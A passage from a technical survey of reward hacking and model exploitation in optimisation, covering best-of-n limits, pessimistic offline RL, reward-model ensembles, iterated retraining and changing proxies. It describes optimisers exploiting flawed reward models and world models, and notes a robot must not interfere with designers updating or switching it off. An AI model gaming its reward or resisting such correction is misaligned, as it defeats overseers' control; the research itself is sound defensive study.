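In best-of-n sampling, the number of answers sampled, n, limits optimisation. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends it as a simpler and almost equally good substitute for a quantilizer. An answer can win only if it appears among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability under the base distribution. The expected hidden cost is therefore at most n times that of the base distribution, so best-of-10 has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. However, the best-of-10 winner beats 91 per cent of the base distribution's answers on average, slightly less than the quantilizer's 95 per cent.

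The safe number of samples can be small. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which quality fell once the number of samples exceeded 16. The experiment's reward model was trained on comparisons in which 25 per cent of the labels were wrong, roughly the rate at which researchers find that human judges disagree.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that every method of selecting answers falls short of a good policy in some cases by at least ¼ × √C × ε, however many answers it samples. Here ε is the reward model's typical error on the base policy's answers, and C measures how rare good answers are. It is the average, over the good policy's answers, of how many times more likely each one is under that policy than under the base policy. With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, the shortfall in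 those cases is at least 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can come close to this limit under strict conditions if n is well chosen, but that it gets worse when n is too large. They propose a different selection rule that in effect applies a chi-squared penalty, so extra samples eventually stop changing the result. As n grew, accuracy on a set of school maths problems rose and then fell under best-of-n, but did not fall under their rule.

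Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, choose n with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to calculate the n at which true value stops rising. It can also tune *soft best-of-n*, which picks among the n answers with probabilities proportional to exp(score/β), the weighting that the KL penalty produces. In an artificial test, they made the proxy misleading only for the top 5 per cent of 60,000 answers. Once n reached about 50, well-tuned soft selection gave about 10 per cent more true reward than always taking the highest-scoring answer.

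HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true value has at most one turning point as n grows. The theorem allows true value to rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, so it does not show that reward hacking is inevitable, as its title claims. It is stated for any bounded true reward, but it needs a further condition on how true value varies with the score. For example, let u be the share of the base model's answers that an answer outscores, and suppose the answer's true value is u − u⁵ + 0.5u⁵⁰. Best-of-n then averages 0.40 with 3 answers, 0.30 with 20 and 0.48 with 1,000, so true value turns twice. A search for a single peak could settle on 3 answers and miss the better result at 1,000.

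The method is limited in practice because it needs true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them once, for a sample of questions, from a stronger but more expensive judge. This works if later questions resemble those in the sample and the judge is reliable on the highest-scoring answers, which it is most likely to score wrongly.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied the same kind of selection in a policy that turns camera images and everyday-language instructions into movements of a robot arm. The policy proposed up to 75 short movements at a time, and a simulator scored each one for progress and safety. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the simulator, such as misplacing objects by about 10 centimetres, and ran 60 tasks ten times each.

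Across all the tasks, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 still raised the share completed safely, from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent with the faulty simulators and to 49.8 per cent with an accurate one. The sharp declines come from tasks that Khattar and colleagues selected because they showed the effect. In one, which involved handing over a can of soda, completion fell from 5 runs in 10 with 5 candidates to 1 in 10 with 75.

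Soft selection helped modestly. With 75 candidates and a simulated arm that responded too weakly, it raised safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent. With misplaced objects, the gain was only about 1 percentage point. No single setting was best for every kind of error.

A count of unsafe choices gives clearer evidence that a wider search does harm. Khattar and colleagues took saved situations from the runs with misplaced objects and applied a strict rule that rejected every movement the simulator predicted to be unsafe. The rule still selected unsafe movements that the simulator had wrongly predicted to be safe, 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75. A filter that uses only the simulator's safety predictions cannot remove these choices.

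## Does it help to penalise what the system is unsure of?

A cap or a KL penalty limits how far the optimiser moves, whether or not its representation is wrong about the options further away. *Pessimism* lowers an option's score when the representation is unreliable for that option. If this works, the optimiser can search without a limit, because poorly represented options no longer get high scores by mistake.

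### Maximising a lower estimate

A pessimistic optimiser maximises a low estimate of true value instead of its best guess. Suppose a farmer knows that 1 unit of fertiliser is worth 0.9 and that the value is rising there by 0.8 per unit. She also knows, from other fields, that this slope falls by at most 0.4 with each further unit. The lowest value that x units could have is then

0.9 + 0.8(x − 1) − 0.2(x − 1)².

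This estimate peaks at 1.7 for 3 units and falls to −56.1 at 20 units. The true value of 3 units is 2.1, more than twice the true value at the edge of the data. The true slope falls by only 0.2 per unit, so her caution makes her stop short of the best amount, which is 5 units.

The lower estimate peaks close to the observed region because it drops further below the best guess as distance from the data grows. Choosing the option with the highest lower estimate also limits the loss. Let L be an estimate that never exceeds the true value V, let a be the option with the highest L, and let b be the truly best option. Then V(a) is at least L(a), which is at least L(b), so the loss from choosing a instead of b is at most V(b) − L(b), the amount by which L underrates the best option.

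The penalty is reliable only if the resulting estimate is no higher than the true value. If the farmer wrongly believes that the slope falls by at most 0.1 per unit, she picks 9 units, expects at least 4.1 and gets 0.9.

### Disagreement and distance

A learning system rarely has such a limit, so it has to estimate how unreliable its predictions are. It can measure how far an option lies from the recorded cases. It can also train an *ensemble*, a group of models that differ in their random starting points or in the subset of the data they are trained on, and measure how much their predictions disagree.

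A distance penalty applies to every remote option, including those the model gets right. It also needs a sensible scale, since moving a robot's hand a centimetre through air matters much less than moving it a centimetre into a table. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives its distance from the learned model of the environment. A penalty on disagreement between models allows more generalisation, because it does not apply to a remote option if they all predict the same result.

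But models can roughly agree and still be wrong. Straight lines fitted to the lower and upper halves of the fertiliser data are about 0.95x + 0.004 and 0.85x + 0.054. At 20 units they predict 19.0 and 17.1, but the true value is −20, so they differ by only about 2 while both are wrong by more than 37. Using the lower prediction for every amount does not help, because both lines slope upwards and the optimiser still picks 20.

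The gap between the two lines reflects uncertainty about the slope, not about whether the relation is linear. If each line were instead fitted to a random half of a large dataset, the two would agree almost perfectly at 20 units, and the ensemble would look even more trustworthy.

### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy from recorded behaviour alone. Model exploitation is a particular danger here, because the system collects no new data that could expose the model's mistakes. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, deal with it in four steps:

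1. They train several networks on the recorded transitions. Each network predicts the next state and reward, along with a spread around that prediction.
2. They simulate short sequences of actions that start from recorded states.
3. At each simulated step, they take the largest spread that any network predicts, multiply it by a weight λ and subtract the result from the predicted reward.
4. They train the policy on these reduced rewards.

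The theory assumes that the measure of uncertainty is never smaller than the model's true error, and that λ is large enough to cover the effect of an error on all later rewards. The reduced return is then never higher than the real return. The trained policy's real return falls short of any other policy's by at most 2λ times the total discounted uncertainty that the other policy meets in the model. The policy that produced the recordings should meet little uncertainty, so the trained policy should do about as well or better.

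Like the safe horizon in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, this guarantee requires a limit on the model's error that developers do not usually have. It can also make the system very cautious. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, future rewards can be worth up to 100. If the model's probabilities for the next state may be off by 1 percentage point, the theoretical penalty is 0.99 per step, which cancels almost all of even the highest reward. Yu and colleagues therefore set λ by hand, and they acknowledge that their measure of uncertainty has no guarantee.

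MOPO's original penalty is based on the spread each network predicts for the next state, not on disagreement between networks, although *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes MOPO-style methods as typically using disagreement. If two networks predict different next states, each with a small spread, the original penalty is small even though at least one network must be wrong.

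Yu and colleagues tested the method on 12 combinations of a simulated robot and a set of recordings, and it scored higher than a similar method without the penalty in 11 of them. It could also go beyond its data, learning to make a simulated cheetah jump from recordings of it running. Its average return for jumping was 4,017, compared with 2,971 for the method without a penalty. The best recorded episode would have earned 1,809.

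### Sending uncertain plans to a dead end

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. The researchers train four networks and measure the largest gap between any two predictions of the next state. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the simulation moves the agent to a state called HALT, where it stays permanently and receives a bad reward at every step. With a reward of −1 per step and a discount of 0.99, HALT is worth −100.

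Suppose a shortcut has a predicted gain of 30 and includes one uncertain step with a penalty of 5. MOPO's policy would take the shortcut and then return to familiar states, which Yu and colleagues consider a possible advantage of their method. MOReL's policy would avoid the shortcut. But a large enough error in the predicted gain can outweigh MOPO's gradual penalty. MOReL avoids this problem because a plan that enters HALT never collects the gain.

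Kidambi and colleagues also trained policies in the same kind of learned model without HALT. For three of the four simulated robots, real performance could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement. With HALT, performance improved stably and nearly continuously. This comparison is more informative than a final score because it shows that further optimisation can reduce real performance and that HALT largely prevents this.

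MOReL had the best result in 12 of 20 combinations of robot and recordings, against 5 for the next best method. On the 12 combinations that Yu and colleagues used, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO averaged 36.6, on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert 100.

But pessimism can't replace missing data. A simulated ant trained pessimistically scored 3,663 when the recordings came from a partly trained policy and 1,001 when they came from an untrained one. Kidambi and colleagues prove that in some environments, if the best policy relies on actions missing from the recordings, no method that learns only from those recordings can match it.

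MOPO's penalty and MOReL's dead end are both still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the penalty to a different training algorithm, with the aim of using it on real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a simulation at the first unreliable transition, and shows that this is equivalent to a version of MOReL in which the dead end gives a reward of zero. This deters a policy only if the policy would otherwise have earned more than zero.

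### Training a model against its own search

A laboratory that wants a brighter fluorescent protein may have thousands of old measurements but no way to test new proteins during the search. A network can learn to predict brightness from those measurements, but a search for the highest prediction may pick a protein whose brightness the network overestimates.

In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) make this search part of the training. They start from recorded designs and adjust each one for 50 steps in the direction that most increases the network's prediction. They then update the network to fit the measurements, lower its scores for the designs the search found and raise its scores for the recorded ones. They repeat both steps until training ends. The final search starts from the best recorded design and also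 takes 50 steps, to stay within the range where training has lowered the scores.

Under several assumptions, a strong enough penalty makes the average score of the designs the search finds no higher than their average true value. But training lowers these designs' scores without checking whether they are bad. In the fertiliser example, the search might find 3 units, and training would then lower the score of an amount that is better than any in the data.

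The conservative model did best on average across seven design tasks, with a normalised score of 0.985, compared with 0.750 for an ordinary search on a single network and 0.852 for a search on the average of an ensemble. The benefit depended on the task. On the task of designing a four-legged robot's body, the ordinary search scored only 0.293, well below the best recorded design's 0.565. On the protein task, both methods scored 0.864, and on a DNA task the conservative model did slightly worse than the ordinary search, with 0.945 against 0.977. The test was lenient, since each method proposed 128 designs and only the best one counted. A laboratory that could make only one protein would care more about the typical proposal.

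### Treating a written reward as evidence

A reward that a person has written down can be unreliable too. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as evidence of what the designer wants. Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. The probability that a designer writes a particular reward is proportional to

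exp(β × intended reward earned in the training environment),

where β reflects how reliable the designer is. The robot reasons backwards from the written reward to the intentions that could explain it. If two possible intentions would have favoured the same behaviour in training, the written reward can't distinguish between them.

Suppose a designer tests a robot on maps of grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. The robot loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes 5 steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes 9 steps and avoids it. The written reward gives lava 0 points, but those maps had no lava, so a value of −10 or +10 would have fitted the tests equally well. If lava is worth −10, 0 or +10, the direct route scores −15, −5 or +5 respectively, and the detour scores −9 in every case.

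Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. If it maximises the average reward, it still crosses, because crossing averages −5 and the detour scores −9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot maximise its worst-case reward instead, and it takes the detour because crossing could score −15. Rewards have no natural zero, so the worst case depends on the zero point the designer chooses. If the designer measures every action relative to one particular action, that action scores zero under every possible reward, and the robot abandons it only for an action that is better under all of them. In the researchers' preliminary tests, comparing each route with typical behaviour in training worked best.

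In the Lavaland experiment, the training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. Robots that used the method crossed lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. This was true even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square. All the robots did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. A lava square that the classifier labels as a target no longer looks unfamiliar, so the planner does not avoid it.

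The rewards in the experiment were simple weighted sums, and no human designers took part. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) builds on the method and describes a careful policy as one whose reward varies little across the possible intentions.

### Ensembles of reward models

Reward models for chatbots have a similar problem with unfamiliar answers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, then combined their scores in three ways. The table uses invented scores to show the difference:

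| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad answer that fools one model | 9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Bad answer that fools all five | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Ranking answers by their average score places the answer that one model overrates above the decent one. Using the lowest score or penalising variance avoids this, but neither method can rule out an answer that every model overrates.

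Coste and colleagues used a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the judge, and reversed a quarter of the labels in some runs. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the gold score fell when they averaged the ensemble's scores and the labels were noisy, but it did not fall when they used the lowest score or the variance penalty. The ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75 per cent compared with a single reward model.

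In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic scores reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without a noticeable loss of quality. With the KL penalty alone and a single reward model, eliminating overoptimisation required a weight of 0.2 and greatly reduced quality.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch and made five reward models from each. The reward models were about equally accurate on familiar answers. But when two reward models made from different language models each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models made from the same language model tended to overrate the same answers.

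An ensemble whose members came from different language models resisted reward hacking better than one whose members shared their early training, but it needed more compute and did not prevent every failure. Policies trained for factual accuracy still wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and chatbots overused formulaic layouts.

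The difference between the two studies probably comes partly from the labels. Coste and colleagues took the gold model's judgements as the truth, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on human-labelled data. If those human labels happen to favour long summaries, every reward model can learn that preference, whatever its random seed. The fertiliser lines fail in much the same way, because they all make the same mistake.

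Later work has tried to reduce the compute that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one network three output layers and found that it resisted overoptimisation about as well as three full reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison that favoured members with small trainable additions inside the network over members that differ only in their output layer. It also warns that single reward models can still inherit systematic biases. Members that share most of a network need less compute, but they may be more likely to make the same errors.

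### Keeping the search near an existing policy

Another approach limits which plans the optimiser can choose from. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to correct a robot arm's policy without retraining it. When a learned value function detects signs that the policy is no longer making progress, a planner generates variations on the policy's next few actions. The variations follow combinations of movements that were common in recorded behaviour. A world model predicts where each variation leads, the robot carries out the beginning of the best one, and the policy then resumes control.

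Crosby and colleagues tested this on ten simulated kitchen tasks, with starting positions altered to make them harder. Across 3,000 pairs of trials with identical starts, the planner raised the success rate from 72.6 to 81.5 per cent. It prevented 369 failures and caused 102. In one task it caused slightly more failures than it prevented, because the world model wrongly predicted that the gripper would grasp a thin wine bottle, and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over. When a real robot had to open a lunchbox, the success rate rose from 40 per cent (120 attempts) to 60 per cent (50 attempts).

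Only part of this gain came from staying near recorded behaviour. On four of the tasks, replacing the recorded combinations of movements with generic smooth variations reduced success from 80.9 to 76.2 per cent. Replacing the value function with another kind reduced it to 67.8 per cent. Crosby and colleagues think the restricted search reduces model exploitation but does not eliminate it.

### The price of caution

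A pessimistic system refuses good options along with bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. This caution can greatly reduce performance. MOPO did worse than the method without a penalty in one case, where the data were recordings of a simulated one-legged robot that included expert behaviour. MOPO scored 23.7 and the method without a penalty scored 56.0, while simply imitating the recordings scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) likewise reports that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance even when the data contain it.

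Someone also has to decide how much caution to apply. In MOPO, the weight λ sets this, and in MOReL, a threshold does. Trabucco and colleagues limit how far the average score of the designs found may exceed the average for the recorded designs. After rescaling the scores, they could use one limit for all the tasks with continuous designs and another for all those with discrete designs, but this doesn't show that the same limits would suit a new problem.

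The two fertiliser lines show how sensitive the result can be to the weight on the penalty. Suppose the optimiser maximises the average of the lines minus λ times the gap between them. The average rises by 0.9 per unit and the gap by 0.1, so the optimiser picks 20 units if λ is below 9 and 0.5 units, where the lines cross, if λ is above 9. No weight makes it pick 5. At 0.5 units it gets 0.475, about half of what it could have had at the edge of the data.

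Squaring the gap makes the choice less abrupt. With a weight of 10, the optimiser then picks exactly 5 units, and any weight between about 5.3 and 90 does better than stopping at the edge of the data. But with a weight of 2 the optimiser still picks 20, and we can't tell from the measurements between 0 and 1 which of these weights is safe.

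## Can the proxy or model be corrected while optimisation goes on?

A pessimistic system avoids options that its representation may have wrong. The alternative is to try some of them and learn from the results. The system optimises a little, someone observes the actual outcome of the option it chose, a training procedure refits the representation with that observation included, and optimisation continues from there.

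This loop supplies data exactly where errors matter. In the earlier example, the proxy scores a million options correctly but gives the highest score to one option worth −100. A random test would almost certainly miss that option, but the optimiser picks it immediately, so a single trial exposes the fault.

That trial also incurs a loss of 100, so the loop works only if people can survive its mistakes. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) cites a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and drove on, dragging the person. People must also be able to see the mistake. If judges like a flattering answer, they will label it as good, and refitting the reward model on that label will reproduce the error.

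### What one bad trial teaches

Suppose the fertiliser optimiser has 100 evenly spaced observations from 0 to 1. Based on its fitted line, it chooses 20 units and gets −20. A straight line refitted to all 101 observations is about 0.96 − 1.01x. The one remote observation outweighs the other hundred because least squares penalises large errors heavily.

The new line slopes downwards, so the optimiser picks 0, predicts a value of 0.96 and gets nothing. Further rounds don't correct this, because the slope stays negative however many observations the optimiser collects at 0. It keeps picking 0 and getting nothing, although 0.9 is available at the edge of the original data.

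A quadratic curve fitted to the same 101 observations finds the best amount, 5 units. If the measurements were exact, the trial would be unnecessary. But if they had noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the squared term's coefficient, estimated from the original observations alone, would have a standard error of 0.13. That is larger than the coefficient itself, and the fitted curve would bend upwards in nearly a quarter of such datasets. With the one trial at 20 units added, the fitted peak is within about 0.2 units of the true best amount 95 per cent of the time.

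New data therefore help only if the representation can express the truth, at least near the place where the optimiser uses it. A farmer can manage with straight lines if she moves in smaller steps and discards old data. Suppose she doubles the amount each season and fits a line to only her last two results. Amounts of 1, 2, 4 and 8 units give her 0.9, 1.6, 2.4 and 1.6. The line slopes upwards until the last pair, when it slopes downwards and she reduces the amount. None of these trials did worse than the edge of the data, whereas the trial at 20 units lost so much that she would need about 13 seasons at the best amount to make up for it.

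### Retraining a world model on a planner's failures

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) applies the loop to a planner called RP1. RP1 uses a network that has learned to improve a plan, instead of searching through thousands of plans. It starts with a plan to do nothing and revises it eight times, each time using the world model's prediction and a value function's score for the predicted outcome. This takes 9 simulations per decision, compared with 9,000 for the strongest conventional planner tested.

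The network learns entirely inside a fixed world model, so it can learn to exploit that model's errors. In one task, a robot arm had to pick up a cube and move it to a target position, using only camera images. Sommer and Schilling found that in some failures the gripper missed the cube, but the world model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. Better planning can't correct such an error, because the world model already predicts that the plan will succeed.

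They therefore ran the trained planners in the simulator that stood in for the real world and collected 3,600 episodes, including the failures. They mixed these equally with the original expert data, retrained the world model on the mixture and then retrained the planner. The table shows the results with two world models, LeWorldModel and PLDM:

| World model | Success before | Success after | "Hard" score before | "Hard" score after |
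|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% |

An arm that does nothing succeeds in 56 per cent of these episodes. The "hard" score is the share of the remaining 44 percentage points that the planner gains, so it does not come from harder tasks. Retraining removed about a third of the failures with LeWorldModel and more than half with PLDM.

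The evidence is stronger for PLDM than for LeWorldModel, where the improvement amounts to three or four of each planner's 150 test episodes. Sommer and Schilling ran the loop twice and kept the better round for each model. On the validation tasks, the second round raised success with PLDM from 83.3 to 90.3 per cent, but success with LeWorldModel fell from 93.0 to 92.8 per cent. They report far fewer predictions of magical grasps with LeWorldModel, though they say exploitation persists to some extent and they can't yet predict when it will return. They did not retrain a model on the same number of ordinary episodes, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

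### When the planner's own data do not help

Much the same loop failed in an earlier experiment. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) studied a planner that starts with random actions and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that most reduces the predicted distance to the goal. On 50 routes through a simulated maze, the predicted distance fell as planning went on, but the real distance did not.

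The *cross-entropy method*, which samples many action sequences and then samples again around the best ones, showed almost no gap on the same routes. However, *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) reports that, with several published world models, this method can also produce plans that succeed only in the model. The paper also cites a case from Boney and colleagues in which the true return fell over successive rounds of planning while the predicted return stayed high.

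Agrawal and colleagues suspected two causes. The planner may reach states unlike any in the data, or the predicted distance may vary so erratically with the actions that the planner gets stuck at false low points. To deal with unfamiliar states, they ran the planner's action sequences in a simulator, recorded the resulting states and retrained the world model on them. They tried this on the three tasks with fast simulators, and it did not improve the planner.

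To deal with the erratic predictions, they used *adversarial training*. For each recorded transition, they looked for the small change to the state and action that most increased the model's prediction error. They then trained the model to predict the recorded next state from the altered state and action. After this training, the planner matched or beat the cross-entropy method on six simulated tasks and one based on recordings of real human movement, and took about a tenth of the time.

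Adversarial training uses no simulator or new trials, so it adds no information about the world. It can remove spurious dips close to the data, like those that let pixel changes make an image classifier label a cat as a bus, but it can't show what happens far from the data. In the fertiliser example, it would teach the model to predict 0.9 for amounts slightly above and below 1 unit, but nothing about 20 units.

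This may explain why retraining helped RP1 but not the planner that Agrawal and colleagues studied. Failing to predict a missed grasp is a specific error, and recordings of missed grasps correct it. When predictions change erratically between one action and the next, a few more correct examples leave most of the irregularities in place. The two experiments also differed in their planners, tasks and world models, so this explanation remains a guess.

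### Asking people which prediction is realistic

Because real trials may be too dangerous or expensive, Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose showing people two predicted transitions and asking which is more physically realistic. No robot has to act, and people need no expertise to notice errors such as an object passing through a wall.

The wording of the question matters. Suppose one simulated route reaches the exit of a maze in three steps by cutting through a wall, and another takes seven steps along the corridors. Someone asked which route is better may choose the short one, which would reward cutting through the wall, but will reject it if asked which route is more realistic.

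The method trains the world model on these answers in the way developers train a reward model on comparisons, but it uses the world model's probability for each transition in place of a reward. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to the agent passing through the wall and 0.2 to the wall stopping it. The predicted probability that a person will prefer the realistic transition is then 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25 per cent. If the person does prefer it, training raises the probability that the model gives to the wall stopping the agent.

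Each comparison provides little information. In small puzzle environments, a model trained from scratch on comparisons needed around a million of them to become about as accurate as one trained on 1,000 observed transitions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore use comparisons to repair an existing model, and concentrate them where it is probably wrong. Their algorithm, RENEW, trains an ensemble of three models, collects more comparisons about states where the three disagree, retrains the models and measures their disagreement again.

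They tested it on mazes, starting with models trained on 500 transitions and allowing 1,600 comparisons. The table gives the percentage of transitions that the model predicted correctly:

| Maze size | Before repair | Questions about random states | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

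RENEW's advantage over random questions shrinks from 6.8 points in the smallest maze to 1.7 in the largest, where the confidence intervals overlap. In *Sokoban*, a box-pushing puzzle, random questions made the model less accurate, while RENEW improved it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that training on inaccurate imagined transitions can overwrite what the model already had right, and that RENEW avoids some of this by leaving familiar states alone.

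A program that knew the true transitions gave every answer in these tests without mistakes, and no people took part. The experiments measured the accuracy of predictions but not how well a planner did with the repaired model, so they show that the model had fewer errors to exploit, but not that a planner exploited it less.

The design has two further limits. First, people get few questions about a wrong prediction if the models agree on it, as the fertiliser lines fitted to random halves of the data do. Second, people can judge only errors they can see. The method is intended for obvious errors, such as a cart passing through a shelf, which anyone can spot. Few people could say whether a cart travelling at 4 metres per second needs 3 metres to stop or 4.

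### Retraining a reward model in rounds

Chatbot developers often run the loop with a reward model. The current policy generates new answers, people compare them, and the developers train a new reward model on the comparisons, then train the policy against it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions.

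In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the base policy, and it eventually became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every version of the method.

Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. This gave later reward models more data, which Gao and colleagues had already found to help. But reward models trained on only the latest comparisons also did much better than those from the first round, despite having no more data, so the source of the data matters as well as the amount.

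Another measurement supports the extremal explanation more directly than Gao and colleagues' experiment could. Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distribution of proxy scores with the distribution of gold scores as the policy moved. The mismatch was small while the policy's answers resembled those in the latest comparisons and grew again once the policy had moved past them. This happened in every round, but the mismatch grew fastest in the first.

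Wolf and colleagues found that a better reward model did not always fix a policy that had already overoptimised. Restarting from the base policy in each round was the most reliable approach. When they continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Long optimisation had made its answers less varied, which left training with few better answers to reinforce. Starting from a blend of old and new policies gave steady improvement on average but could not recover the worst runs. It is therefore safer to correct the reward model before the policy has moved far, or to keep an earlier policy to return to.

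As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model's labels count as correct, so the results don't account for any mistakes that human judges would repeat in every round.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method for correcting the reward model without new comparisons, which cost money. As the policy changes, the method refits the reward model to the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the policy has become more likely to write. The policy reached a higher final reward than with standard training, which stagnated. The paper argues that standard training can miss the best policy even with unlimited data, because it fits the reward model to the base policy's answers rather than the current policy's.

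Reweighting helps when the old data contain some answers like the new ones, but it can't replace observations that nobody has made. In the fertiliser example, putting all the weight on amounts close to 1 unit would lower the fitted slope from 0.9 to 0.8, but the optimiser would still pick 20 units.

### A proxy that changes with the situation

A proxy that omits some attributes can still be accurate for small changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use this to show how a designer can keep the omitted attributes from being depleted. In their extended model, the designer looks at the world at regular intervals and can give the robot a new proxy or switch it off.

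This power alone does not guarantee a good outcome, because between two checks the robot might destroy a huge amount of an attribute missing from the proxy for a tiny gain in one that the proxy covers. In the worst case, the designer can do no better than to switch the robot off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it sacrifices a missing attribute only to free resources for one in the proxy.

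The designer chooses attributes by their *sensitivity*, which is how much true value rises for each extra unit of budget spent on the attribute. If the proxy covers the most sensitive attributes, an efficient robot moves resources to where they do more good, so any small gain in the proxy raises true value. The designer can repeat the choice as priorities change, provided the robot changes the world only a little between updates. This guarantees an improvement but may stop short of the optimum.

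To guarantee the optimum, the robot must also keep every missing attribute exactly where it is. The designer then gives it a proxy that covers the most and the least sensitive attributes, lets it trade one for the other, and chooses a new pair at the next update. In the content recommender, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level, so the lowest attribute is always the most sensitive. Suppose the system starts with too much revenue and too little well-being:

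| Proxy covers | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| Revenue and well-being | 5.83 | 4 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.66 |
| Revenue and engagement quality | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.83 |
| Diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Optimising three incomplete proxies in succession reaches the best possible state, whereas optimising the fixed proxy of revenue and engagement quality would have ended at 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that both assumptions about the robot are hard to implement. The robot must also not interfere with the designer's ability to change the proxy.

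Neth replies that the scheme requires the measurements that the proxy was meant to avoid. Any attribute may have to enter the proxy at some point, so the designer must be able to measure all of them. To choose the first pair in the table, the designer has to know that well-being is at 2 and that a unit of budget does four times as much good there as in revenue. That takes a measure of true value. The robot also can't easily hold an attribute constant if nobody can measure it. Neth adds that the result relies on compactness, a condition he rejects.

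Neth's objection is decisive if an attribute can't be measured at all, but it has less force if measurement is possible and expensive. The scheme needs sensitivities only when the designer updates the proxy. A company could not survey its users' well-being after every recommendation, but it might do so twice a year. Retraining a reward model works in a similar way, with a limited number of expensive judgements used to correct a proxy that scores everything in between. Neth accepts that changing the proxy over time can sometimes prevent the failure.

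### Stopping when things get worse

Neth suggests a less demanding procedure, which he calls *chill optimization*. People build the best proxy they can, let the system optimise it, and stop when they notice that true value is falling. They then look for a better proxy and start again. They need to know only whether things are getting better or worse, not by how much, nor why each attribute matters. The procedure relies on watching the results, unlike the formal stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues.

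The farmer who doubles the amount each season follows this procedure. She notices the fall at 8 units and goes back to 4, which is worth 2.4, close to the best possible value of 2.5. Neth does not promise that the procedure will always work this well. It may never reach the optimum, and if true value falls from the first step, people will end up slightly worse off than when they started.

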